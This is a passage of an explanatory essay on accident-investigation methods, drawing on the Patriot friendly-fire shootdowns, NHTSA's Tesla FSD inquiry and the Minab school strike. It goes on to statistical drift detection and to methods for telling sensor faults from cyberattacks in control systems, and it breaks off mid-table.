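During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Patriot is a ground-based air defence system whose computer tracks and classifies approaching objects. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF Board of Inquiry, which are detailed enough to show how four common methods of tracing causes differ.

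Investigators usually begin with a timeline. They list each event with its time and source, convert all the times to one clock, and mark the gaps. Even the date of the Tornado's loss needs this treatment. The Ministry of Defence gives it as 23:48 on 22 March, which was 02:48 on 23 March in Kuwait, and the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* uses the later date. The main events were:

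1. Before engine start, the ground crew tested the Tornado's identification equipment and found it working.
2. During the mission, the navigator checked the equipment's switches at the appropriate times. No firm evidence shows that the equipment answered a single query on the whole flight.
3. The pilot began to descend towards the base.
4. The Patriot crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, coming directly at them.
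5. The battery queried the aircraft's identity and received no reply.
6. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired in self-defence.
7. The missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet.

The timeline shows that the identification equipment could have failed at any point after the ground check. It is less useful for finding conditions that existed all along, such as a code that nobody had loaded. An adversary's action would appear as an event that nobody on the investigators' side can explain, unless the adversary had also altered the clocks or deleted the entry.

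### A fault tree for the missing reply

To build a fault tree, an investigator writes the accident at the top and asks what had to be true for it to happen. An AND gate joins conditions that all had to hold, and an OR gate joins alternatives that would each have been enough. The investigator repeats the question for each condition until reaching events that evidence can confirm or exclude.

The Tornado should have identified itself through a system called identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a radio query triggers an automatic reply. Coalition aircraft used an encrypted version, Mode 4, and an unencrypted one, Mode 1. A simplified tree looks like this:

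- **Patriot destroys a friendly aircraft** if all of these hold:
  - The computer classifies the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which requires both:
    - a flight path that matches the computer's criteria AND
    - no IFF reply, meaning no Mode 4 reply AND no Mode 1 reply
  - The rules of engagement allow the crew to fire
  - The crew fires before the classification changes

The Board considered the possible reasons for the missing Mode 4 reply. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working throughout. The Board discounted external damage to the Tornado's equipment and concluded that the navigator had not switched it off, deliberately or by accident. That left a fault in the aircraft, most likely in the power supply. The Board found that the cockpit might not display certain power failures, so the crew did not know they had a problem.

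Mode 1 failed for a separate reason, because the battery had no Mode 1 codes loaded. The Board counted this as a contributory factor, but the tree gives reason to doubt how much it mattered on this flight. If the power failure disabled both modes, the Tornado would not have replied even if the battery had loaded the codes.

Ignoring a shared cause like this can make the calculated probability of failure far too low. Suppose that each mode fails on one flight in 100. If the failures are independent, both modes fail on one flight in 10,000. If the modes also share a power supply that fails on one flight in 1,000, both fail on about 11 flights in 10,000. A jammer that blocks both replies belongs in the same place in the tree, but its probability is harder to estimate because an opponent who sees it succeed will probably use it more often.

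A fault tree built from component failures tends to leave out design decisions that were implemented as intended but were unwise. The Patriot's software applied its criteria for anti-radiation missiles as specified, but those criteria covered many kinds of missile from around the world, and the Tornado's descent matched them. The Board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

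### From the crew to the organisation

Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) for US naval aviation. It builds on James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, which Winfield and colleagues explain in their 2020 framework for robot accidents. Each layer of defence, from an alarm to a regulation, has holes like a slice of cheese, and an accident happens when the holes line up. An HFACS analyst starts with the action closest to the accident and works upwards through four levels, choosing from a fixed list of categories at each one. The Tornado evidence might fit as follows:

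- **Unsafe acts:** The Patriot crew made a mistaken decision to fire. It was not a violation, because they followed the rules of engagement.
- **Preconditions:** They had about a minute, and no direct link to their battalion headquarters. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they relied on a radio relay through another battery and could not see the wider air picture.
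- **Supervision:** Their commanders had put the battery into operation without that equipment.
- **Organisational influences:** The Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training covered generic threats, with little on false alarms.

Standard categories help an organisation that has many accidents to compare. If missing communications equipment appears in ten reports out of fifty, the problem extends beyond one battery. The method is less useful for analysing machine faults. HFACS has a category for the technological environment, but an analyst using it would treat the Tornado's power supply and the Patriot's software mainly as background to a human error. Two analysts may also put the same fact in different categories.

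HFACS has no level for an opponent's actions, and its "violations" are rule-breaking by an organisation's own people. If an intruder had put a false missile track on the crew's screen, the analyst would probably record it as a precondition for the crew's mistake. The report might then recommend more training for the crew, even though the intruder had deceived them.

### What each controller believed

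Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST) for accidents in which many parts behave as intended. CAST treats an accident as a failure of control over a hazard. It has five steps:

1. Define the loss and the safety rule that should have prevented it, such as "air defences must not fire on friendly aircraft".
2. Draw the control structure: who or what gives commands to whom, and what information comes back.
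3. For each controller, human or machine, establish what it was responsible for, what it did, what information it had, and why the action made sense at the time.
4. Look for problems that affect the whole structure, such as poor coordination or gradual changes in practice.
5. Recommend changes to the structure.

The third step is especially useful in the Tornado case. The Patriot crew believed a missile was coming because their screen showed one and the IFF query had gone unanswered. The Tornado crew had no warning that their IFF had failed. Airspace planners had a procedure for aircraft with failed IFF, but a crew could follow it only if they knew about the failure. The planners had also set the return route without taking the Patriot batteries' positions into account. Each group's actions were reasonable given what it knew, and none had the information to correct the others.

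CAST also directs attention to the computer. The RAF Board describes the battery's operation as "autonomous", meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined automation in the usual sense and found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriot engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would give about four false warnings alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its missile warnings would be for friendly aircraft.

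In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, traces the mismatch to the system's design. He reports that Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, among friendly aircraft, where a wrong classification is more likely. The Tornado case therefore involves changed operating conditions as well as a fault in the aircraft.

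In CAST, false feedback to a controller appears in the same place in the diagram whether it comes from a broken sensor or an attacker. This helps designers see where they need a second source of information, but it doesn't tell an investigator which of the two occurred. William Young and Leveson later extended the underlying theory to security. CAST also doesn't estimate probabilities or rank causes, and it depends on access to planners and managers who may be reluctant to talk.

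What investigators find depends partly on how far up this structure they look. According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command said that a failure in the Tornado's IFF led Patriot to misidentify it, and that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures. The RAF Board agreed on both points but also listed the procedures as contributory factors, along with training, classification criteria, airspace planning and the instructions to aircrew. Central Command's account points towards repairing the transponder. The Defense Science Board wanted that problem fixed too. It found that Mode 4 had performed "very poorly" across the campaign, as in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had put enough effort into solving the problem. It also recommended giving operators more control. It cautioned that there was often too little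 data to establish the exact causes of the Patriot incidents.

### The second shootdown

On 2 April 2003, about ten days after the loss of the Tornado, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Hawley reports that Army commanders had by then ordered units to keep their launchers on standby, apparently to get a second look before any launch. But the system stayed in automatic mode, in which it fires at a target unless an operator stops it.

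In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference then created a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile and picked up the F/A-18 instead.

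The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's version, which differs from Hawley's. In it, two batteries and the command centre each mistook the aircraft for a missile, each became more confident because of the others' reports, and the centre ordered the launch. Central Command's summary did not explain why the operators were fooled. Hawley, who led the Army's later study of the human factors, does explain it, but his account appeared 14 years after the event. In either version, if both batteries' tracks had the same cause, their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

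The two accounts also differ on discipline. Hawley writes that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because the evidence available at the time would have justified stopping the engagement. He calls this hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command's spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted. Both statements could be true if a senior officer rejected the board's recommendation.

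The commanders sensibly acted quickly after the Tornado, but their change depended on everyone remembering what "ready" meant in automatic mode. A short review could have tested the change by walking through the next alarm and checking what the system would do at each order. The delivery company should do the same with any temporary rule. If the rule requires operators to take manual control whenever the position jumps, someone should check what the drone does in the seconds before they respond.

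Formal findings came much later. The RAF Board's summary appeared in May 2004, 14 months after the accident. The Select Committee on Public Accounts' *Twenty-First Report* attributes the delay partly to a separate study of the aircraft's IFF and partly to difficulty getting American technical data in a compatible format. Central Command released its summary on the F/A-18 after 20 months.

After the second shootdown, the US Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. Patriot launched no more missiles in that campaign. Hawley notes that the restriction also made Patriot almost useless against ballistic missiles, which often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission. By luck, no more ballistic missiles came. The Army later changed its training to include false classifications, but Hawley reported in 2017 that similar errors still occurred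 in tests when events did not follow the script.

### Rival explanations for the drone crash

The delivery company can avoid settling too early on one explanation by writing down several and looking for evidence that would exclude each. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) gives a useful starting list of causes of misbehavior in autonomous systems: malfunctions and software bugs, more complex system failures, changing environmental conditions, hacking and human error. The drone's log already makes a motor fault unlikely, because the motors obeyed their commands. It also counts against simple jamming, because the receiver had a valid fix throughout, which such jamming would normally have prevented.

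The remaining explanations appear below. Some can be true together, such as the missing cross-check and any of the position errors. When the evidence makes an explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, investigators have to weigh probabilities.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in this drone's receiver or antenna | The error follows the drone to other streets, while other drones pass the same corner safely | An independent receiver recorded the same shift at the same place and time |
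| Firmware defect across the fleet | Receivers with the same firmware repeat the error when given the same signals | A receiver of a different make, given the same signals, reports the same shift |
| Reflections from the towers | Satellites behind the towers give wrong distances and those in clear view do not; the error returns when the satellites are back in the same positions | A receiver on open ground nearby recorded the same shift at the same moment |
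| Spoofing | The satellite distances shift together towards one false position; other receivers within range may show errors at the same time | Raw signal samples from the flight, played into a healthy receiver, give the true position |
| Operator action | A command, changed setting or unapproved route appears in the records before the crash | Complete, authenticated records show no such command or change, and the drone was on its approved route |
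| No cross-check in the flight software | The software follows a slow slide from any source, even when the motion sensors disagree | The same software and settings, given the recorded data in simulation, reject the slide |

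## Checking whether the operating conditions changed

Investigators should check early whether a failed system met conditions it was not built for, because the check is quick. For the delivery drone, one person with the weather records, the approved route and the logs of earlier flights could make a start in an afternoon, whereas testing a receiver for a firmware defect may take weeks. An early check can also prevent a long search for a fault or an attack that never happened. A camera facing low sun may lose an object just as a failing camera would, and a reflected satellite signal can resemble a counterfeit one.

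### Three comparisons

Investigators should start with the operational design domain. The delivery company's domain might allow flights in daylight, in winds below 10 metres a second, with at least six satellites in clear view. Investigators write the measured value next to each limit. On the street of towers, the wind and light may have been acceptable while the drone had a clear view of only four satellites. In that case, the drone was outside its domain, and somebody has to explain why the planning software sent it there. If nobody measured a value, the entry should read "unknown" rather than "within limits".

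A maker can include a condition in the domain without training the model on many examples of it, so investigators next compare the conditions during the failure with the training data. Suppose the domain permits dusk flights among glass towers, but only 40 of the 200,000 images used to train the drone's obstacle-detection model show glass towers at dusk. Engineers wrote the drone's position software by hand, so investigators would look at its test flights instead.

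Investigators then compare the failure with recent successful runs. Suppose the company's drones had passed the same corner 300 times without trouble. If reflections caused a slide on one pass in 100, independently each time, the chance of 300 clean passes would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The clean passes are therefore evidence against a frequent reflection problem, but much weaker evidence if they all took place in the morning and the crash in the afternoon, because reflections depend on where the satellites are. GPS satellites return to nearly the same positions about four minutes earlier each day, so ten days after a crash at 15:00, the company could fly the corner at about 14:20 and see whether the error comes back.

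Successful runs also give investigators a comparison. If they look only at crashes, any condition that is common during normal operation will appear in most of them and may look like a cause.

### Tesla's cars in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA is making all three comparisons in its inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which uses only cameras to observe the road. It opened the inquiry in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026 it had identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In the additional crashes identified from Tesla's responses, the software also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

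NHTSA then upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* explains that regulators take this step when they have enough information to suggest a real and significant problem, and that it can end in a recall or a finding of no defect. In October 2026, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reported that the analysis was continuing and covered an estimated 3.2 million vehicles.

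The questions NHTSA put to Tesla in July 2026, in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), make a useful model for other investigators:

- **Operating limits:** How far away can the system detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare? Which conditions can it not recognise at all?
- **Training data:** How many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust did Tesla use to train and test the software that triggers its vision failsafe? NHTSA also wanted ten randomly chosen examples of each condition.
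- **Other driving:** How many miles have Tesla's cars covered each month in each driving mode, and how does performance compare between software versions?

Investigators need mileage because nine crashes alone can't show that poor visibility is dangerous. Suppose cars drove 100 million miles with the system on, 2 million of them in poor visibility, and had 90 crashes, 9 of them in poor visibility. The rate would be 4.5 crashes per million miles in poor visibility and about 0.8 otherwise, more than five times as high. NHTSA requested mileage by month, driving mode and car model, but not by visibility, so it would need another source, such as weather records, to calculate these rates.

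The true number of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

Even the operating limits are in dispute. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" in reply to a post saying that it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, but a footnote on Tesla's website requires active supervision. NHTSA asked Tesla whether Musk's statement and 14 other public examples were accurate. Tesla can't treat fog as an unforeseen condition if the operating domain includes it, and if the domain excludes it, the system needs to recognise fog and give the driver time to take over. The design is at issue in either case. NHTSA opened its inquiry with a broad question that included whether the system responded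 appropriately to poor visibility, and has accordingly defined the alleged defect as a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver appropriately.

A comparison with earlier runs should also cover the maker's own changes. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. If drivers missed more warnings afterwards, that change could be the reason, rather than the weather. Tesla also began developing an update to its degradation detection in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it.

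### What exactly changed

A finding that conditions changed is too vague to act on, because four different problems can make a system's inputs unlike those it was built for, and they need different repairs.

| Problem | Example | A quick check | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| New environment | The drone starts serving a district of glass towers | Does a healthy drone of the same type have the same trouble there? | Retrain, change the route or narrow the domain |
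| Degraded sensor | Scratches blur the drone's camera | Does the camera also blur a test card at the depot? | Clean or replace the sensor |
| Broken data pipeline | A failed connection fills the wind reading with zeros | Does the value at the source match the value the model received? | Repair the connection |
| Outdated reference data | The map lacks a crane that went up last month | When did someone last check the map against the site? | Update the record and limit how old it may be |

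A broken data pipeline (the programs that collect and deliver a model's inputs) or a worn-out sensor is a fault under the definitions used here, unless somebody caused it on purpose. A new environment or an outdated map involves changed operating conditions, although a company that never updates its maps is responsible for that problem. The environment can also change for only an hour, as on the flooded roads that have caused trouble for Waymo's driverless cars.

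### A score that grows when conditions change

When a system repeats the same task many times, investigators can test for change statistically. Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, train a small neural network to tell newer data from older data. If nothing has changed, the network can do no better than chance, so accuracy that stays above chance shows that the new data differ from the old.

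The method turns these guesses into a score that starts at 1. After n guesses, of which S were correct, the score is

M = e^S ÷ ((1 + e) ÷ 2)^n

where e is about 2.718. In practice, each correct guess multiplies the score by 1.46 and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.54. The average of those two numbers is 1, so when nothing has changed the score should neither grow nor shrink on average. Mathematicians call such a sequence a martingale.

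The system raises an alarm if the score reaches 100. Thirteen correct guesses in a row would be enough. With no real change, the probability of ever reaching 100 is at most 1/100, however long the monitoring lasts. The same limit applies to a gambler who enters a fair casino with £1 and leaves on reaching £100. If the chance of success were greater than 1/100, the gambler would leave with more than £1 on average, and the casino would not be fair. The limit applies to each score separately, so with two scores the probability of a false alarm could be as high as 2/100.

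A single score can show that something has changed. To find out what changed, Hindy and colleagues ran two scores at once on a simulated aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. They calculated one from the camera images and the other from the aircraft's estimated distance and heading relative to the centreline. They reasoned that a failing camera would alter the images first, while an unfamiliar airport with a wider runway would also alter how the aircraft moved. They imitated a failing camera by adding gradually increasing noise to the images, and used New York's JFK airport, which was not in the training data, as the new environment.

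| Change introduced | Average samples before the image score raised an alarm | Average samples before the movement score raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor degradation | 15.5 | 26.2 |
| New environment | 22.7 | 16.4 |

Both scores eventually reached 100 in both cases, so the diagnosis depends on which reached it first. The first alarm was correct every time. When the researchers halved the brightness of the images and added a third score designed to detect that change, the first alarm was less reliable. The brightness score came first in 89% of trials, and the image score came first in the rest. An investigator who finds two alarms in a log therefore needs their exact times, and should be less confident in the diagnosis if they are close together.

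Repairs worked much better when they matched the cause of the failure. The aircraft's average squared error in estimating its position and heading was 0.17 before any change and 0.771 at the new airport. Replacing the sensor, the wrong repair in this case, only reduced the error to 0.759, while retraining with extra weight on recent images reduced it to 0.225. With the noisy camera, the same retraining reduced the error from 0.885 to 0.428, but a new sensor reduced it to 0.175.

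The method needs a series of samples, so it can't diagnose a single crash from the crash data alone. The delivery company could instead apply it to stored logs from the weeks before the crash, with one score for the camera images and another for the drones' movements. It may miss mild changes, because the score tends to grow only if the network guesses correctly more than about 62% of the time, and usually shrinks below that. Harmless changes, such as leaves turning brown in autumn, can also set off an alarm. An alarm gives the investigators a reason to examine what changed, but they still have to show that the change contributed to the crash.

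### Separating new customers from broken data

Many systems make decisions from tables of records instead of camera images, and in these systems a broken data pipeline can look very much like a change in the world. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music streaming service that uses a model to predict which customers will cancel. If the recorded listening time falls, customers may really be listening less, which makes them more likely to cancel. Or a program may have failed to match customers to their listening records and filled the gaps with zeros, in which case their likelihood of cancelling hasn't changed.

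The researchers separate the two by working from older records for which the right answers are known. The procedure has four steps:

1. Identify what has broken in the pipeline, using records such as the age of a data file or the share of failed matches.
2. Introduce the same damage into the older records.
3. Give more weight to the types of customer who are now more common, judging this only from data that the damage has not affected.
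4. Run the model on the altered records and compare its predictions with the known answers. Then undo one fault at a time to see how much each repair would help.

Suppose a delivery company uses a model to predict whether a drone can land safely at an address. In spring, 80% of deliveries went to suburbs, where the model was right 98% of the time, and 20% went to high-rise streets, where it was right 85% of the time. By autumn, half the deliveries go to high-rise streets, and a failed connection has replaced every wind reading with zero. When engineers replace the wind readings in the spring records with zeros, the model's accuracy on those records falls to 94% in the suburbs and 75% on high-rise streets.

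- Spring: 0.8 × 98 + 0.2 × 85 = 95.4%
- Autumn deliveries with working wind data: 0.5 × 98 + 0.5 × 85 = 91.5%
- Autumn deliveries with broken wind data: 0.5 × 94 + 0.5 × 75 = 84.5%

The overall fall is 10.9 percentage points. Repairing the connection would recover 7 of them, and the remaining 3.9 come from the move to harder streets. If the engineers had used the spring mix of addresses, they would have estimated that the repair would recover only 5.2 points. The calculation assumes that landing among towers is no harder in autumn than in spring, which someone should check.

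Leest and colleagues tested the method on twelve public datasets from the TableShift benchmark and on three others, covering cancelled music subscriptions, trip durations and loan defaults. The data already contained real differences between groups or periods, and the researchers added six kinds of simulated fault, including missing values, failed matches between tables, stale summaries and changed category codes. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, in estimating the model's current accuracy when data were missing.

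| Assumption | TableShift | Music subscriptions | Loan defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 3.4 | 13.5 | 6.7 |
| Only the population changed | 2.6 | 4.9 | 1.8 |
| Only the recording of data changed | 5.8 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| Both changed (the new method) | 1.7 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

The new method was usually the most accurate, but for loan defaults, assuming no change gave a better estimate of the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms.

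In week 6 of a simulated twelve-week case at the music service, correcting a changed payment code would have helped most. The most conspicuous fault was that a substantial share of records lacked customer profiles, but restoring them would have helped little. In week 8, the method missed a sharp fall in performance that coincided with a near doubling of cancellations.

In the main experiments, the researchers specified in the method's input which faults were present. Its errors grew when they left some out. The method is therefore better suited to measuring how much a known fault contributed than to discovering an unknown one. Nobody has yet shown that it works on real incidents.

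### An outdated record of a school in Minab

Outdated reference data is easy to overlook because every sensor and program may still be working. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Focus.ua's *Провал розвідки і технологій*, citing a Bloomberg report, says that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children.

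The school in Minab stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which also draws on Bloomberg, describes what officials said about an unreleased Pentagon inquiry. Satellite images had shown changes at the site for almost a decade, including walls and separate entrances that divided the school from the compound. An analyst noted some of these changes in 2019, but in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

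US forces were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir's decision-support software, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff select and rank targets. The head of US Central Command said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when. The available reporting does not show that software independently chose to attack a school. A Ukrainian drone developer quoted in Livingstone (2026), *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, saw in the strike a familiar danger of "semi-autonomous warfare", but that phrase could suggest more machine control than the accounts describe.

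The officials also blamed over-reliance on the software. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to detect old or contradictory intelligence on its own. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data fed into Maven or for detecting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing points to a failure of its software. Palantir could be right about the contract, but there would still be a dangerous gap if the staff believed the software was checking the data and the company believed the staff were. Focus.ua reports that Central Command had cut its team for reducing civilian harm from ten people to one, and that nobody from the team reviewed the site before the strike.

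These findings are provisional. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the inquiry began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike. According to Focus.ua, the Pentagon said in September that the inquiry was continuing, and it had not published the full report. Outlook India credits The Washington Post while the other press accounts credit Bloomberg, but their details are so similar that they should not count as independent confirmation.

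An investigator with access could settle much of the argument about Maven from ordinary documents. The contract and training materials would show whether the software was supposed to flag old records. Saved screens would show whether the staff could see when someone had last verified the site. If Maven was supposed to give a warning and didn't, the software had a fault as well as bad data. Palantir has since added functions that recheck intelligence and look for reasons to remove a site from the target list. This suggests such a check was feasible, but not that Palantir had promised one earlier.

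Checking a sample of other old entries against recent images would be equally important. If many were wrong, correcting only the Minab record would do little to prevent another such strike.

### When an opponent makes the change

The main objection to this check is that an adversary can change the conditions deliberately, for example by hiding vehicles under netting or setting out inflatable tanks. An investigator who finds that the scene was unlike the training data, and stops there, may record an attack as an accidental change in conditions. Hindy and colleagues tested no deliberate changes, and their method could not recognise one, because noise in an image raises its score whether it comes from a worn sensor or an adversary's laser.

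Decoys are a harder problem than camouflage because a good decoy resembles the training data. Suppose delivery drones land on a printed marker, and thieves put a copy on a nearby roof. A drone lands there and the thieves take the parcel. The weather is within limits, the marker looks like thousands of others in the training data, and earlier flights went normally. None of the three comparisons would show anything unusual, and the two scores might not rise.

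Evidence of intent has to come from outside the comparisons. A copied marker on a roof is strong evidence because it has no obvious innocent use, whereas a tarpaulin over the real marker might belong to a builder. Timing can also help, for instance if the obstruction appeared an hour before a valuable delivery and was gone by evening. So can the narrowness of the effect, since fog affects every camera on a street while a counterfeit marker affects only the drones that use it. But narrowness is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone searching after a crash can usually find something unusual about the circumstances.

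An opponent's reaction may be the most informative evidence. If the company quietly changes its marker's design and copies of the new design appear within a week, coincidence is unlikely. Purchase records, camera footage or messages could then connect the copies to a person. Until investigators have such evidence, they can record that a second marker was on the roof and leave open who put it there and why. They should also keep images of it out of the next training set until they know, because an opponent can poison a model by placing objects where the system will collect training data.

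## Telling faults from attacks in sensor and control data

If the weather, the route and the training data don't explain a failure, investigators can examine the sensor and control data the system recorded as it failed. They usually start with residuals, the differences between predicted and measured values.

### What a residual can show

A drone's flight computer predicts each position reading from its satellite receiver before it arrives. It takes its last position estimate and adds the movement the motion sensors have registered since. The residual is the receiver's position minus this prediction. The computer then corrects the prediction by moving it part of the way towards the receiver's position, and repeats the process with this new estimate. Engineers call such a program an observer. The best-known kind, the Kalman filter, sets the size of the correction according to how noisy the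 model and the sensor are.

Noise makes the residual fluctuate even in a healthy drone, so a common test squares it and divides by its normal variance:

J = r² ÷ σ²

If the noise follows a bell curve, J exceeds 6.63 in about 1 of every 100 healthy readings. With a standard deviation (σ) of 3 metres, a sudden 30-metre jump gives J = 30² ÷ 3² = 100, which is an obvious alarm.

The delivery drone's position drifted by 1.5 metres a second instead. If its observer corrects the estimate by 30% of the residual every second, the residual stops growing at 1.5 ÷ 0.3 = 5 metres, where the correction matches the drift. That gives J = 25 ÷ 9 ≈ 2.8, which is too low to raise an alarm, although the estimate ends up more than 26 metres off. *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) describes the same weakness in drones' detectors, which respond well to abrupt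 errors but miss a slow drift until it has become large.

Investigators can avoid this problem after the crash by starting from the last position they trust and adding up the motion-sensor readings without letting the satellite fixes correct them. The gap between the calculated position and the satellite fixes then grows to the full 30 metres. But motion sensors have errors too. A constant acceleration error of 0.05 metres per second squared produces a position error of ½ × 0.05 × 20² = 10 metres after twenty seconds and 90 metres after a minute. A 30-metre slide would therefore stand out if it took twenty seconds, but not if it took a minute.

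Even a clear residual doesn't identify the cause, because a reflection, a counterfeit signal and a firmware error can all produce the same residual. To tell them apart, investigators need further evidence, such as the direction of the disturbance, the point where it entered the system, or the records of other receivers.

### Comparing the directions of faults and attacks

*On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks* (Roy and Dey, 2023) uses direction to distinguish faults from attacks. Work on the problem began earlier, in sensor networks. Roy and Dey recount that Basile and colleagues separated faulty from malicious sensor data in 2006 with hidden Markov models, which use a sequence of readings to infer a condition that can't be observed directly.

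Roy and Dey describe a machine by the equation

rate of change of x = Ax + Bu + η

Here x is the machine's state (its speed and rate of turn, for instance), u is the set of commands, and η is an unknown input. The matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, and B describes how commands change it. An attacker who adds α to the commands produces η = Bα. A fault of size f produces η = Ef, where E contains the directions in which known faults change the state. Engineers can obtain E from a failure analysis of the design.

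The test has two steps. An observer first estimates η by running a copy of the model next to the real machine and pushing the copy towards the measured state. The error e between the two changes as

rate of change of e = Ae + η − (correction)

If the correction is strong enough, it forces e to zero and holds it there. The equation then reduces to 0 = η − (correction), so the smoothed correction is an estimate of the unknown input.

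The second step compares two distances:

M = (distance from η to the range of B) − (distance from η to the range of E)

The range of a matrix is the set of all outputs it can produce. η is closer to the known faults when M is positive, and closer to the effects an attacker could produce through the commands when M is negative.

In Roy and Dey's example, B = (3, 2) and E = (2, 5), so each range is a line through the origin. The distance from a point (a, b) to the line through the origin and (c, d) is |ad − bc| ÷ √(c² + d²).

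- **Unit fault, η = (2, 5):** the distance to the attack line is |2 × 2 − 5 × 3| ÷ √13 = 11 ÷ 3.61 = 3.05, and the distance to the fault line is 0. The score is +3.05.
- **Unit attack, η = (3, 2):** the distance to the attack line is 0, and the distance to the fault line is |3 × 5 − 2 × 2| ÷ √29 = 11 ÷ 5.39 = 2.04. The score is −2.04.

Roy and Dey simulated one fault and one attack on this system, and the test classified both correctly. The fault's score was zero or negative for the first 0.2 seconds, while the observer was still settling, so an investigator should disregard the start of a record.

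The test depends heavily on its assumptions, including that a fault and an attack never happen together. If a unit fault and a unit attack coincide, η is (5, 7) and the score is 3.05 − 2.04 = +1.01, which indicates a fault. In this example, an attacker who waited for a fault could add a disturbance of nearly 1.5 units before the score turned negative.

The test also has no category for changed conditions. A gust that pushes the drone in the direction (1, 0) is 0.55 from the attack line and 0.93 from the fault line, so it scores −0.37 and counts as an attack. Investigators would do better to report both distances, because neither is small compared with the gust's size of 1, which suggests that neither explanation fits.

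Roy and Dey also assume that sensors measure the whole state and that nobody has tampered with the measurements. The test could therefore help with a hijacked command link, but it doesn't suit the delivery drone, whose false position came in through a sensor.

Finally, the test fails when the two ranges share a direction. A weak motor and a false command to the same motor may push a drone in the same way. If E were (6, 4), which is twice B, both distances would be zero for any fault or attack, and so would the score. This limit is serious because faults are common in motors and other actuators. If a machine has enough independent controls to push its state in every direction, the distance to the range of B is always zero, so no fault can score above zero.

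An attack can mimic a fault only if the fault's direction lies within the range of B. Roy and Dey overlook this condition when they describe an attack as indistinguishable from a fault if α = B†Ef, where B† is the generalised inverse of B. That formula always gives the false command that comes closest to reproducing the fault, but the closest one may still be far off. In the example, B†E is (3 × 2 + 2 × 5) ÷ 13 = 1.23, which produces a push of (3.69, 2.46) where the fault would produce (2, 5). This attack scores −2.51, so the test still labels it an attack.

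### Checking both ends of a control link

An attacker who controls the link between a machine and its controller can keep the residual close to zero. In a covert attack, the attacker changes the commands and then subtracts the effect of that change from the measurements before they reach the controller, so the machine appears to be following the original commands.

*Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (Xue, Shen and colleagues, 2025) puts one detector at the controller and another at the machine. The first compares its predictions with the measurements the controller receives. The second runs a copy of the controller, works out which command the real measurements should have produced, and compares it with the command that arrived. When a fault occurs, the controller reacts correctly to the odd measurements, so the commands still match.

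| Alarm at the controller | Alarm at the machine | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Neither a fault nor an attack |
| Yes | No | Fault |
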